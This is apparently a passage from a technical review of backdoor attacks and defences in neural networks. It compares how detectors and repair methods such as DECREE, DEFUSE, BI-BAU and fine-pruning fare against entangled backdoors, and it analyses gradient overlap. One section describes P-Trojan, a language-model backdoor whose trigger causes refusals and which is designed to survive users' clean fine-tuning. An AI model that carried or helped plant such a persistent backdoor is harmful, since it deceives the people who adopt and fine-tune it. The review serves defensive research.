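In *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026) attribute the failure of supervised defences to entangled representations, but don't measure the entanglement. The DRUPE results are better evidence, because DECREE needs neither labels nor a target class and still failed. When Tao and colleagues left out the terms that spread the triggered images apart, DECREE again detected every encoder with a backdoor. Moving triggered images closer to clean ones was enough to defeat Beatrix, but DECREE failed only when the triggered images also stopped resembling each other.

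DECREE might still work if a defender ran it on many random sets of images. Tao and colleagues put the chance of picking 15 images whose triggered versions all land near the same reference picture at about two in ten million. But in their test, DECREE was 95% accurate when only 80% of the images landed near the same one. If that accuracy holds for sets of 15 drawn from three equal groups, about one random set in 1,200 would be good enough. A defender could try that many sets, though each extra search might raise a false alarm on a clean encoder.

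Fine-pruning reduced DRUPE's attack success from 97.2% to 85.3% and fine-tuning reduced it to 81.2%, and both lowered accuracy by five or six points. The paper doesn't test these repairs on BadEncoder, so overlap may not be why they worked so poorly. On another task, training the encoder and classifier together cut attack success from 96.7% to 48.6%, and accuracy rose from 74.4% to 76.2%. Tao and colleagues argue that few users have the resources to retrain a large encoder. The backdoor would then survive because users can't retrain the encoder, not because the clean task depends on the backdoor.

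The paper's reviewers noted that it relies on older training methods and covers only images. In a brief test with a newer method and a vision transformer, DRUPE still succeeded 84.0% of the time.

### Comparing an image with its representation

The backdoor has to give triggered images representations that don't match what they show, however well those images blend in with clean ones. Two detectors from 2026 look for this mismatch. *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes an image generator to draw a picture from the suspect encoder's representation, then uses a trusted second encoder to compare the drawing with the original image. If a photograph of a dog has the representation of a banana, the generator should draw a banana or something meaningless.

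The detection scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5 in these tests. DEFUSE scored between 0.81 and 0.96 on seven attacks. On DRUPE, it scored 0.81, compared with 0.47 for DECREE. DBCL, which looks for unusual local density, scored 0.79 on DRUPE, so the triggered images in this test probably still differed from clean ones in local density.

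These scores are less impressive when triggers are rare. On DRUPE, DEFUSE found 80.2% of triggered images, and 84.7% of the images it flagged had a trigger. If half the test images were triggered, as the scores for random guessing suggest, it wrongly flagged about 14% of clean images. At the same error rates, if only 1% of images had triggers, about one in nineteen flagged images would contain a trigger. When Chen and colleagues tested defences with triggers on 1% of images, almost all failed. DEFUSE and DBCL still worked against one attack, on the image-text model CLIP.

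*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the suspect representation agrees with those of several trusted encoders, without the drawing step. The check is trained on matched and mismatched representations of clean images, so it needs no labels or triggered examples, and the paper reports substantial gains over earlier defences. Its theoretical guarantee covers mismatches with a randomly chosen image, so it doesn't directly apply to a backdoor, which always shifts the representation towards the target class. Both methods also require a good trusted encoder, which a defender might simply use instead of the suspect one.

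DEFUSE can also redraw an incoming image before the model classifies it. This cut attack success from 95.2% to 8.0% for one CLIP backdoor and from 88.9% to zero for another. Accuracy on the triggered images rose from zero to only 22.0% and 28.4%, respectively, while the same models classify about 60% of clean images correctly. Redrawing doesn't change the encoder, so the backdoor still works when someone uses the encoder without that step.

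## Gradient overlap in image classifiers and language models

Representations and neurons show what a backdoored model does now, while gradients show how further training would change it. Let g_b be the gradient of the error on triggered inputs, measured against the attacker's label, and g_c the gradient of the error on clean inputs. A small training step of size η on clean data changes the weights θ by −ηg_c, and the backdoor's error becomes approximately

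$$L_b(\theta-\eta g_c)\ \approx\ L_b(\theta)-\eta\,\|g_b\|\,\|g_c\|\cos\psi,$$

where ψ is the angle between the two gradients. The step strengthens the backdoor if ψ is below 90° and weakens it if ψ is above 90°.

This formula supports two opposite predictions about which backdoors are hard to remove. If the gradients are orthogonal (at right angles), clean training doesn't affect the backdoor, so it should last longest. Liu and colleagues' 2018 argument that fine-tuning can't change idle neurons is a special case of this. But an orthogonal backdoor should also be the easiest to cut out, because removing it needn't affect the clean task. If the gradients overlap, clean training can affect the backdoor, but it may reinforce the backdoor or be unable to weaken it without losing accuracy.

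*Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) contains both predictions. It supports the first with theorems and states the second in its hypotheses about defences.

### Why an orthogonal backdoor should persist

Zhang and colleagues borrow from continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another. They found that networks learn a backdoor within about ten passes over the data and the clean task more slowly, so they treat the two as successive tasks. Let θ_b be the weights after the backdoor stage and θ_c the weights after the clean stage. With the same linear approximation that Xiao and colleagues used for watermarks, the output for a triggered input x_b is

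$$f(x_b,\theta_c)=f(x_b,\theta_b)+\nabla_\theta f(x_b,\theta_b)\cdot(\theta_c-\theta_b).$$

If the gradient is orthogonal to the weight change, the last term is zero and the backdoor stays exactly as it was.

In one experiment consistent with this, they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on data with a BadNets backdoor for ten epochs, then on clean data alone for another hundred. Attack success was still 100%, and the angle between the gradients was about 73°. Min and colleagues found that fine-tuning sometimes removes BadNets backdoors, so a hundred epochs of clean training might work in other networks.

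For gradients that overlap, Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound. Let r_b be the average squared error on triggered inputs before clean training and r̃_b the same error afterwards. Then

$$\tilde r_b\ \le\ 2r_b+K\,\big\|\phi(X_c)^{\top}\phi(X_b)\big\|_F^2,$$

where φ again stands for the gradient of the output, X_c and X_b are the clean and triggered inputs, and K doesn't depend on the overlap between them. When the overlap is small, the backdoor must survive. They also conclude that a large overlap means clean training will weaken the backdoor, but a large upper bound only permits a large error.

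Like Xiao and colleagues' kernel bound for watermarks, this bound does not depend on the direction in which the score changes. Suppose a score of 1 means the target class and 0 means any other. If clean training moves a triggered input's score from 1 to either 2 or 0, the squared error is 1, but the move to 2 strengthens the backdoor and the move to 0 erases it.

High clean accuracy doesn't show whether the backdoor and clean-task gradients are orthogonal or aligned. *Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis* argues, from a theory of kernel models, that an effective attack changes predictions on the original data very little. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* proves that its attack has a limited effect on the clean task. Orthogonal gradients would explain these results, but so would aligned gradients, because learning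 the backdoor would then slightly help the clean task.

### Measuring the angle

Zhang and colleagues measure orthogonality by computing the average gradient over the whole network for 1,024 clean images and for 1,024 triggered images, then converting the cosine similarity of the two averages into an angle. Following earlier work, they count about 70° as orthogonal. This threshold is generous, since the cosine of 70° is 0.34.

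On CIFAR-10, the angles between backdoor and clean gradients ranged from 43° to 79° across thirteen attacks. All are below 90°, so a small gradient step on clean data should slightly strengthen all of these backdoors. The composite backdoor, whose trigger is a combination of ordinary objects, had the lowest angle. A model with no backdoor had an angle of 42°, presumably between the gradients for two groups of ordinary images. If so, the composite backdoor's gradients are about as close to clean gradients as clean gradients are to each other.

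Averaging gradients over clean inputs can hide the overlap that matters for repair. Suppose a network has two weights, and two clean inputs have gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their average is (1, 0), which is at 90° to a backdoor gradient of (0, 1). But any weight change that affects the backdoor also changes the output for at least one of the clean inputs, because only a change of zero is orthogonal to both gradients. The measured angle misses this overlap, but the bound above would reflect it because it uses the gradients of individual inputs.

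The angle also depends heavily on the network. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, it was 79° in a ResNet-18, 60° in a small network with four convolutional layers, and 47° in a ResNet-18 with a smoother activation function. Attack success was at least 99% in all three. Zhang and colleagues report no repairs of the 47° network, so their results don't show whether BadNets becomes hard to remove at that angle.

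### Which backdoors survived repair

Zhang and colleagues expect pruning and unlearning defences to work best on orthogonal backdoors. Their unlearning defences are Neural Attention Distillation and SEAM, the fine-tuning method that also weakened Xiao and colleagues' watermarks. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on CIFAR-10 after repair, for eight of the thirteen attack types. Before repair, every type succeeded at least 94% of the time.

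| Attack | Trigger | Angle | Fine-pruning | Distillation | SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | small patch | 79° | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Lira | learned faint noise | 73° | 60.4 | 100.0 | 2.0 |
| SIG | faint stripes | 72° | 79.1 | 96.5 | 0.1 |
| WaNet | slight warping | 65° | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| DFST | image style | 64° | 0.1 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Instagram | photo filter | 62° | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
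| Reflection | imitation of a reflection | 61° | 99.9 | 99.0 | 27.0 |
| Composite | two ordinary objects | 43° | 91.3 | 93.9 | 52.4 |

The composite and Reflection backdoors fit the prediction that overlap makes repair harder, but the others mostly don't. Fine-pruning and distillation removed three backdoors with angles between 62° and 65°, yet failed against Lira and SIG, which count as orthogonal. Across all thirteen attacks, the correlation between the angle and the attack success rate remaining after distillation is about −0.41, but it weakens to −0.14 without the composite attack. Zhang and colleagues write that SIG's angle is below 65°, which would fit the prediction better, but they measured 72°.

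Results on German traffic signs show that resistance to removal depends on more than the trigger. Fine-pruning and distillation each removed the Lira backdoor, while the Instagram and DFST backdoors kept between 65% and 78% of their success.

In the earlier example with aeroplanes and cars, training on clean pictures would weaken a composite backdoor. In the real network, fine-pruning barely affected the backdoor. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points, compared with 2.0 points for a clean model given the same treatment. Because the backdoor remained, the result does not show whether removing it would damage the clean task.

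SEAM comes closer to such a test. Zhang and colleagues also applied it to a clean model, a control that many papers lack, and accuracy fell by 1.2 points. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points when SEAM removed SIG, 3.2 when it removed Lira, and 3.4 when it removed the ordinary BadNets backdoor. SIG and Lira had resisted other repairs, but removing them lowered accuracy about as much as removing BadNets.

### Linearity and detection

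Zhang and colleagues measure a second property, linearity, to explain why detectors fail. They select the 3% of neurons that contribute most to the response to triggered inputs and treat them as a small network. They then add random noise to this network's inputs and check how well a linear function predicts the change in each layer's output, with a score of 1 for a perfect fit. They attribute high scores to the very large activations that triggers produce, because common activation functions are close to linear at large values.

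BadNets and Blend scored 0.99 and 1.00, compared with 0.68 for the composite backdoor and 0.47 for a clean model. A strong, nearly linear signal should also move triggered inputs into their own cluster. Activation clustering detected every poisoned example from BadNets and Blend but none from the composite attack. However, SPECTRE detected 80% of the composite examples, so the paper's claim that this attack resists all defences is too strong.

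A classifier for detecting backdoors from raw weights gave a similar ordering. Its AUC was 1.00 for patch triggers, 0.84 for Blend and 0.62 for WaNet. Linearity may explain the low AUC for WaNet, which had a linearity score of 0.82, but not the gap between patch triggers and Blend.

### Changing the angle of one attack

Comparing different triggers changes many things at once. Zhang and colleagues therefore also took three triggers and varied how the attacker trained each one.

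In one variation, the trigger worked only on images from a single source class. For a patch trigger, this lowered the angle from 79° to between 47° and 50°. After distillation, attack success was about 12% for two pairs of source and target classes and 43% for the third, compared with 0.8% for the ordinary patch. This is better evidence that overlap hinders repair. But the angle was almost the same for all three pairs, so it can't explain why attack success remained so much higher for one of them.

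Another variation kept the backdoored model's weights or activations close to those of a clean model. With WaNet, this lowered the angle to as little as 54°, but fine-pruning and distillation still cut attack success to 2–4%. The constraint did make the backdoor harder to detect. The WaNet trigger's Neural Cleanse score fell from above the alarm threshold of 2 to 0.8 under the strongest constraint on the weights.

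A possible explanation is that the angle matters less than the features the backdoor uses. A trigger that works on only one source class requires the network to recognise that class, and a composite trigger requires it to recognise two objects. Keeping the weights close to a clean model's adds no requirement of this kind. Reflection doesn't obviously fit, and no experiment here tests the explanation directly.

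The poisoning rate had little effect on the angle. For a patch trigger, the angle was 78° at a 1% rate and 79° at 10%, and for Blend it was 74° and 73°. If low poisoning rates entangle representations, as Min and colleagues argue, the angle doesn't reflect it. Fine-pruning and distillation reduced attack success to below 6% at both rates, but lowered accuracy by four to six points at 1% and two to three at 10%. This gives some support to the idea that repairing lightly poisoned models reduces their accuracy more, although the accuracy loss increased again at a 50% rate.

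### Repair as deliberate forgetting

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* extends this account to repairing backdoored models. Catastrophic forgetting is a network's tendency to lose an earlier task when it learns a new one. Continual-learning researchers usually try to prevent it, but here the defender wants the network to forget the backdoor and keep the clean task. The paper defines unlearning as complete when the repaired model gives the same outputs as a model that never had the backdoor, on both clean and triggered inputs. A triggered image must therefore get the label it would have had without the backdoor.

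Under the linear approximation, the paper concludes that the repair should move the weights opposite to the backdoor's direction and at right angles to the clean task's direction. No repair can do both exactly if the two directions overlap.

That conflict is less severe than it sounds. Let b and c be directions of length 1 for the backdoor and the clean task, with an angle α between them. The defender wants a weight change Δ that lowers the backdoor's output by 1 and leaves the clean output alone, so b·Δ = −1 and c·Δ = 0. A solution exists whenever the directions are not parallel:

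$$\Delta=-\frac{b-(\cos\alpha)\,c}{\sin^2\alpha},\qquad \|\Delta\|=\frac{1}{\sin\alpha}.$$

The change has length 1.02 at 79°, 1.47 at 43° (the composite backdoor's angle), and 5.8 at 10°. So more overlap requires a larger change but doesn't by itself force a loss of clean accuracy. With many clean inputs, the change must be orthogonal to all of their gradients, which may be impossible, as in the earlier case with two weights. Larger changes also make the linear approximation less reliable.

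In practice, the defender doesn't know b, so the paper's method, BI-BAU, searches for substitutes. It alters clean images so that the suspect model misclassifies them while their content stays recognisable, then trains the model on the altered images with their correct labels. Additional terms push the weights away from the backdoor and protect the weights that matter most for clean data.

On CIFAR-10, the version that doesn't need to know the target class reduced average attack success across eight attacks from 99.6% to 1.4% and lowered accuracy by an average of 4.3 points. Accuracy fell by 10.5 points for SIG and 8.9 for Narcissus, but by an average of 2.6 for the other six. The paper attributes the large losses to low orthogonality. Yet Zhang and colleagues measured nearly the same angle for SIG as for Blend, and the accuracy loss for Blend here was only 2.7 points. A second set of results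 in the same paper also shows a smaller loss for SIG, of 6.5 points.

The pattern changed again on a vision transformer. Removing Blend lowered accuracy by 22 points and removing SIG lowered it by almost 20, whereas removing Narcissus lowered it by about four points and Reflection by three. An attack's supposed orthogonality does not reliably predict how much accuracy a different network will lose when the attack is removed.

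A more direct test deliberately increased the overlap. The paper modified Qi and colleagues' Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch attacks by also training the network to place triggered images close to clean images of the target class. BI-BAU still reduced attack success to 2.3% and 9.6%, but accuracy fell by an average of 17.6 points, compared with 9.0 points for the original attacks.

This is the clearest evidence that deeper entanglement can make backdoor removal reduce accuracy more, but it comes from two models and a single repair method designed to prioritise removal over accuracy. Min and colleagues' Feature Shift Tuning had removed adversarial embedding, another attack that explicitly penalises distance between representations, while losing only about two points of accuracy. Nobody has yet tried that method on the enhanced attacks, so removing them could reduce accuracy by much less than 17.6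 points.

### How much the missing trigger costs

If the defender could estimate the weight change that installed the backdoor, they could repair the model by subtracting that change from the weights. Clean accuracy would fall only to the extent that the clean task relied on the same change. In practice, a defender who knows the trigger can find a suitable direction in which to change the weights by training on triggered images with correct labels, because this training directly counteracts the backdoor.

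The 2026 paper includes this ideal case as a reference, in which a defender with real triggered images and a small clean dataset fine-tunes the model on both. The table compares the accuracy lost in this case with the loss from BI-BAU, which has no triggered images. Both columns come from the same CIFAR-10 results.

| Attack | Loss with real triggered images | Loss with BI-BAU |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.1 | 6.3 |
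| SIG | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Narcissus | 4.9 | 7.8 |
| Adap-Blend | 3.7 | 7.8 |
| Adap-Patch | 3.4 | 10.3 |

Attack success with real triggered images was below 0.5% in every row. For the four attacks that the paper regards as entangled, knowing the trigger prevented between a third and two thirds of the accuracy loss, so much of the loss came from having to guess where the backdoor was. Even when the trigger was known, those four attacks lost slightly more accuracy than BadNets, so entanglement itself may have caused a small part of the loss. The paper doesn't report known-trigger results for the enhanced attacks, where they would be most informative.

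The paper also tested whether repaired models relearn the backdoor when briefly retrained on data that includes a few poisoned examples. On average, attack success returned to 12.5% after BI-BAU but to between 45% and 78% after five other methods. Even in the ideal case, where the repair used real triggered images, the Reflection backdoor's success rate rebounded from 2.6% to 70.8%.

Pushing harder against the backdoor made its removal more durable but reduced accuracy. In tests on four attacks, the backdoor could still be reactivated after adversarial training alone, with attack success returning to 66%. Adding the terms that push against the backdoor cut this to 7% and lowered accuracy by another 4.3 points. The terms that protect clean data recovered 3.3 of those points.

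### A language-model backdoor designed to agree with clean training

Unlike these image attacks, the language-model attack P-Trojan is designed to make clean training strengthen the backdoor (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*). An attacker releases a backdoored model, and unsuspecting users fine-tune it on clean data for their own purposes. The attacker chooses a trigger for which the backdoor's gradient aligns with the gradient of a clean task. If the alignment holds, each clean training step should also preserve the backdoor.

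Cui and colleagues planted the backdoor in three small models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The clean task was to judge whether a film review is positive or negative, and the trigger made the model refuse to answer. They fine-tuned each backdoored model on clean reviews, then on mathematics problems and programming tasks. During the second stage they mixed in clean reviews, a common precaution called replay that stops a model from forgetting its earlier task.

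The table gives attack success in per cent at release, after the clean reviews, and after the second stage. BadEdit changes the weights directly instead of training on poisoned data.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-1.5B | LLaMA3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger of rare words | 46 → 0 → 0 | 87 → 4 → 2 |
| Trigger optimised only for attack success | 100 → 4 → 17 | 100 → 77 → 29 |
| BadEdit | 53 → 54 → 52 | 49 → 53 → 55 |
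| P-Trojan | 100 → 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 → 100 |

The second row is the most useful comparison because its trigger was also optimised and worked perfectly at release, but did not persist. Optimisation alone therefore does not explain P-Trojan's persistence. P-Trojan also kept a 100% success rate when the clean task was mathematics instead of film reviews.

BadEdit was not designed for gradient agreement. It succeeded only about half the time on these two models, but further training hardly changed that rate. Its gradients might agree with those of the clean task by accident, or backdoors may be able to persist for reasons other than gradient agreement.

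### Does the gradient explanation hold?

Cui and colleagues compare an ordinary trigger with P-Trojan, whose gradient is more similar to the clean task's (0.60 versus 0.20). After clean fine-tuning, the ordinary trigger's success rate fell from 100% to 70%, while P-Trojan's stayed at 100%. A similarity of 0.20 means the ordinary trigger's gradient mildly agrees with the clean one, so fine-tuning should have strengthened that backdoor slightly. Cui and colleagues instead describe the two gradients as conflicting.

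The mismatch may arise because the gradients are measured with respect to the outputs of the model's final layer, whereas fine-tuning changes weights. Suppose an output layer computes Wh from a representation h, and e is the error in its result. The gradient with respect to h is Wᵀe, and the gradient with respect to W is ehᵀ. Two inputs with the same error e but orthogonal representations therefore have identical gradients with respect to h and orthogonal gradients with respect to W. A training step on one input would leave the layer's output for the other unchanged.

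Their first theorem also can't be right as stated. It says that the difference between the backdoor and clean losses is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{2-2\cos\psi},$$

so the losses would have to be equal whenever the two gradients point in the same direction. Consider a model with two possible answers that gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 for one input and 0.6 for another with the same correct answer. The gradients at the final layer point in the same direction, but the losses are 0.11 and 0.51.

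The formula at the start of this section gives a simpler argument for persistence, but that argument applies only while the model trains on the task whose gradient agrees with the backdoor's. A backdoor gradient that agrees with the gradient for film reviews may not agree with the one for mathematics or programming. The replay test on Qwen2.5-1.5B supports this. All figures are percentages measured after training on mathematics and code.

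| Second-stage training | Attack success | Film reviews | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, no replay | 67 | 80.8 | 46.0 | 45.8 |
| All weights, with replay of clean reviews | 100 | 87.8 | 41.0 | 46.2 |
| Some weights frozen | 100 | 95.0 | 58.2 | 9.8 |

Without replay, the model partly forgot both the film-review task and the backdoor. It kept more of its accuracy on reviews with replay, but it also kept the backdoor entirely. A user who adds clean examples to protect a useful skill may therefore protect the backdoor as well. Replay doesn't preserve every backdoor, though. In LLaMA3.2-1B, the success rate of the trigger optimised only for attack success fell from 77% to 29% even with replay.

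The test shows that replay prevented forgetting, but not that clean reviews strengthen the backdoor. Freezing weights preserved the backdoor just as well, and that only limits how much the model can change. To separate the two explanations, one could take the model whose attack success had fallen to 67%, train it on clean reviews alone, and see whether the rate rises. Cui and colleagues reversed the order of the two stages, but attack success was 99% before the clean reviews and 98% after them, so it could hardly have risen.

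Their results also don't show that the clean task depends on the backdoor. They tried to remove P-Trojan only by fine-tuning on clean data, which the attack was built to withstand. Training on triggered prompts with correct answers would counteract the backdoor directly, and gradient agreement on clean data gives no reason to expect this training to fail. BI-BAU might have a similar effect without requiring the trigger, but so far it works only on vision and image-text models.

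P-Trojan may make a model worse at mathematics, which the paper's summary doesn't mention. After both stages with replay, the 1.5-billion-parameter model with P-Trojan solved 41% of the mathematics problems, compared with 59% for a model without a backdoor and 54% to 55% for models with the other backdoors. With the stages reversed, it solved 58%, so the backdoor doesn't always cause this drop.

The backdoor survived every round of clean training in the main tests, but its activations remained easy to distinguish despite the agreement between gradients. BadActs, a detector that checks a model's internal activations, caught 99% of triggered prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B while wrongly flagging 10% of clean ones. Cui and colleagues consider that false-alarm rate a practical limitation for screening.

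## Where entangled backdoors can still be found

Image backdoors whose representations are hard to separate from clean ones may leave traces elsewhere, as P-Trojan did in its model's activations. The network still has to give a different answer when the trigger appears, and the mechanism that produces it could be detectable in single neurons, in other layers or in how the model learns.

In published measurements, attacks that hide in the representations leave neuron traces of roughly the usual size, and a defender usually needs the trigger to see them. These measurements don't support the idea that hiding a backdoor in one place always leaves more evidence in another.

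### Two measures of a suspicious neuron

Xu, Liu and colleagues, whose tests of fine-pruning were part of a larger comparison, wanted to know whether attacks that are hard to see in images and representations are also hard to see in the network's neurons. They use two measures. The first is the trigger-activated change. Write $f_k(x)$ for the output of neuron k on a clean image x, and T(x) for the same image with the trigger. Over a set D of clean images, the measure is

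$$\mathrm{TAC}_k=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big\|f_k(x)-f_k(T(x))\big\|.$$

A "neuron" here is a channel of a convolutional network. Each channel outputs a grid of numbers, so the formula takes the length of the difference between two grids. Computing this length requires the trigger, so it is useful for studying known backdoors but not as a defence.

The channel Lipschitz constant needs only the weights. It limits how far a channel's output can move when its input moves by a given amount. If a channel computes w·u from an input u, then

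$$|w\cdot u-w\cdot v|\le\|w\|\,\|u-v\|,$$

so a channel with weights (3, 4) can turn an input change of length 1 into an output change of at most 5. A channel with an unusually high constant might be the one that amplifies a small trigger. CLP, the pruning method that uses no data, deletes such channels. But the constant covers every possible input change, and the change that a channel amplifies most may be one that the clean task needs.

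A high value on either measure doesn't show that the backdoor is separate from the clean task. In the two-feature example, the separate trigger moved an input from (−1, 0) to (−1, 1), changing the second neuron by 1. The entangled trigger moved it to (1, 0), changing the first neuron by 2. The trigger-activated change is therefore larger in the entangled case, but the defender can't delete the first neuron without destroying the clean task. A defender can tell the two cases apart only by deleting the neurons with the highest values and measuring clean accuracy afterward.

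Xu, Liu and colleagues did this for ten attacks. In plots of 512 neurons, some neurons in the backdoored models changed far more than any in a clean model. For each attack, they found a cut-off that removed the backdoor while clean accuracy stayed high. The neurons that mattered most to these backdoors were evidently not needed for the clean task. A real defender couldn't repeat the test, because ranking the neurons and checking which cut-off works both require the true trigger.

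### Feature-hiding attacks among the twelve

The comparison covers 12 attacks and 17 defences: four pruning methods, five kinds of fine-tuning, five detectors for backdoored models, two detectors for triggered inputs and one method that filters training data. Xu, Liu and colleagues report results against all 12 attacks only for the nine pruning and fine-tuning methods, which repair a model without revealing whether it had a backdoor.

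They cite four attacks as explicitly penalising the distance between triggered and clean representations (adversarial embedding, the Wasserstein backdoor, DEFEAT and Zhong and colleagues' attack), but none of these is among the 12. The closest of the 12 is SSDT, which works only on chosen source classes and adds terms to the training loss that obscure the difference between normal and malicious inputs. Adap-Blend is designed to hide in the representations through the training data alone, and DFST is designed to stop the network from learning simple trigger features.

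Their CIFAR-10 results for these three attacks and ordinary Blend are below, as attack success in per cent with clean accuracy in brackets. ANP adds noise to the weights to find backdoor neurons. RNP makes the model unlearn clean data and then recover it, which exposes neurons that the clean task doesn't use.

| Repair | Blend | Adap-Blend | SSDT | DFST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 (94.4) | 99.7 (92.7) | 90.3 (93.7) | 100.0 (95.2) |
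| ANP (pruning) | 0.3 (93.6) | 67.7 (86.5) | 0.6 (93.9) | 3.7 (94.6) |
| CLP (pruning) | 0.5 (90.3) | 99.6 (92.5) | 1.2 (93.7) | 3.5 (92.4) |
| RNP (pruning) | 58.0 (94.6) | 1.6 (78.6) | 3.3 (94.0) | 12.7 (93.3) |
| Plain fine-tuning | 99.6 (91.6) | 98.7 (92.4) | 0.7 (93.7) | 2.1 (95.0) |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 1.7 (92.5) | 22.4 (91.2) | 0.6 (93.2) | 0.0 (94.7) |
| Feature Shift Tuning | 100.0 (93.4) | 1.2 (90.9) | 0.2 (92.9) | 2.7 (93.1) |

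SSDT and DFST fit the claim that hidden attacks have exposed neurons. Almost every repair removed them, and accuracy hardly moved.

Adap-Blend fits it badly. ANP and CLP, which search for suspicious neurons, cut the success rate of ordinary Blend to below 1%. Against Adap-Blend, CLP had no effect, and ANP left two thirds of the attack's success while lowering accuracy by six points. RNP removed the backdoor but lowered accuracy by 14 points. These results suggest that hiding the backdoor in the representations also made it harder to find among the neurons. This is consistent with a separate analysis in the same paper, in which Xu, Liu and colleagues tried to split each model's features into benign and backdoor parts. Adap-Blend was one of the attacks with less prominent backdoor features, and they note that such attacks resist repair better.

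Fine-tuning produced different results. Feature Shift Tuning nearly eliminated Adap-Blend with a loss of 1.8 points but left ordinary Blend at 100%. The two attacks used different patterns in these tests, so the disguise may not explain either contrast.

Zhu and colleagues' sharpness-aware fine-tuning was the most reliable repair. On CIFAR-10, it brought the success rates of all 12 attacks below 25%, and no model lost more than three points of accuracy. Narcissus, at 24.0%, and Adap-Blend, at 22.4%, were the most successful afterwards. The repair did much worse on a 200-class set of larger photographs, where SSDT still succeeded 76% of the time and Narcissus 83%. The default settings had cut clean accuracy on that set to 46.5%, so Xu, Liu and colleagues shortened the training, which may have weakened the repair.

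The conclusion that feature-hiding attacks have prominent neurons is therefore only an extrapolation for latent-distance attacks, and one older result suggests otherwise. Even using the true trigger, Tan and Shokri could not completely remove the adversarial embedding backdoor by pruning until accuracy had fallen to 20%.

The two tests rank neurons differently, though. Tan and Shokri's defender compared a neuron's average activation with and without the trigger, whereas the trigger-activated change compares each image with its own triggered version. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 and 3 on two clean images, and 3 and 1 when they carry the trigger. Its average is 2 either way, so the older method finds no difference, but the neuron's trigger-activated change is 2. Adversarial embedding is designed to match clean and triggered inputs as groups, which would defeat a comparison of averages. Ranking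 by trigger-activated change might have found the right neurons sooner, but nobody seems to have tried it on this attack.

Detectors that screen incoming images also did worse against Adap-Blend than against Blend. Scale-up brightens an image and checks whether the prediction stays the same, on the theory that a trigger's effect survives such changes. IBD-PSC scales the model's weights instead. It caught every image with the Blend trigger and wrongly flagged 0.9% of clean images, but with Adap-Blend it caught only 54% of triggered images and wrongly flagged 12% of clean ones. Scale-up caught 99% of Blend images and 69% of Adap-Blend images, with many false alarms in both cases.

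### Footprints in three spaces

Repair results show only indirectly how visible a backdoor is, because a repair can fail for many reasons. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured the traces backdoors leave directly in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*. They trained models with ten attacks on four image datasets, mostly at two poisoning rates. They then measured how much each trigger changed the image (the input footprint), how far it separated triggered from clean representations (the feature footprint), and how strongly the backdoor concentrated in particular channels (the parameter footprint).

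The scores below are average percentile ranks, where 0 is the smallest footprint among the models for the same dataset. Xu, Liu and colleagues used the Grond attack to show that an attacker who controls training can also reduce the neuron traces.

| Attack | Input | Feature | Parameter | Settings with at least 80% attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 8 of 8 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 1 of 8 |
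| Blend | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 7 of 8 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 6 of 8 |
| DFST | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 8 of 8 |
| Grond | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 1 of 8 |

Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend have small feature footprints and moderate parameter footprints. Their parameter footprints are no larger than those of BadNets and Blend, the ordinary attacks they most resemble, so there is no sign that making the backdoor less visible in the representations made it more visible in the neurons.

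DFST has the second-largest feature footprint of the ten. Although it is designed to discourage simple features, it doesn't make the features of triggered images resemble those of clean ones, so its easy removal in the earlier comparison is poor evidence about entangled backdoors.

The pattern across all 76 models is similar. Feature and parameter measures had an average rank correlation of +0.35 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.49), so a backdoor that left a weaker trace in the representations tended to leave a somewhat weaker one in the neurons too. Tajalli and colleagues emphasise a trade-off between hiding the trigger in the image and hiding the backdoor in the network's parameters. Less visible triggers did tend to leave larger traces in the parameters, but the correlation was only −0.24 and its interval includes zero.

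A closer comparison comes from two CIFAR-100 models with the same poisoning rate and triggers of nearly the same strength.

| Measure | Blend | Adap-Blend |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 99.7% | 90.6% |
| Separation into clusters | 0.435 | 0.038 |
| Distance between triggered and clean representations | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| Highest channel Lipschitz constant (clean model: 4.92) | 4.73 | 6.32 |
| Highest trigger-activated change | 6.46 | 6.62 |
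| Combined neuron measure | 10.2 | 9.9 |

The combined measure divides a channel's trigger response in the backdoored model by its response in a clean one, then multiplies the result by the channel's Lipschitz constant. If the trigger changes a channel by 6 in the backdoored model and by 3 in the clean one, and the channel's constant is 2, the channel scores 4. Dividing by the clean response matters because a strong trigger disturbs even a network without a backdoor.

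Adap-Blend nearly erased the clusters and almost halved the distance, but two of the three neuron measures barely changed. The third, the Lipschitz constant, rose from 4.92 to 6.32, but it is also the least stable. When Tajalli and colleagues retrained four attacks with new random seeds, the constant typically varied by about 17%, so the 28% rise is less than twice the usual variation. The constant's ranking of the attacks in one run also did not predict its ranking in the next.

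This instability matters because the Lipschitz constant is the only one of these measures a defender can compute from the weights alone. The others require the trigger or the poisoned training images. The model backdoored with ordinary Blend has a slightly lower constant than the clean model, so a defender who checked only this number would have missed the backdoor.

### Small footprints and failed attacks

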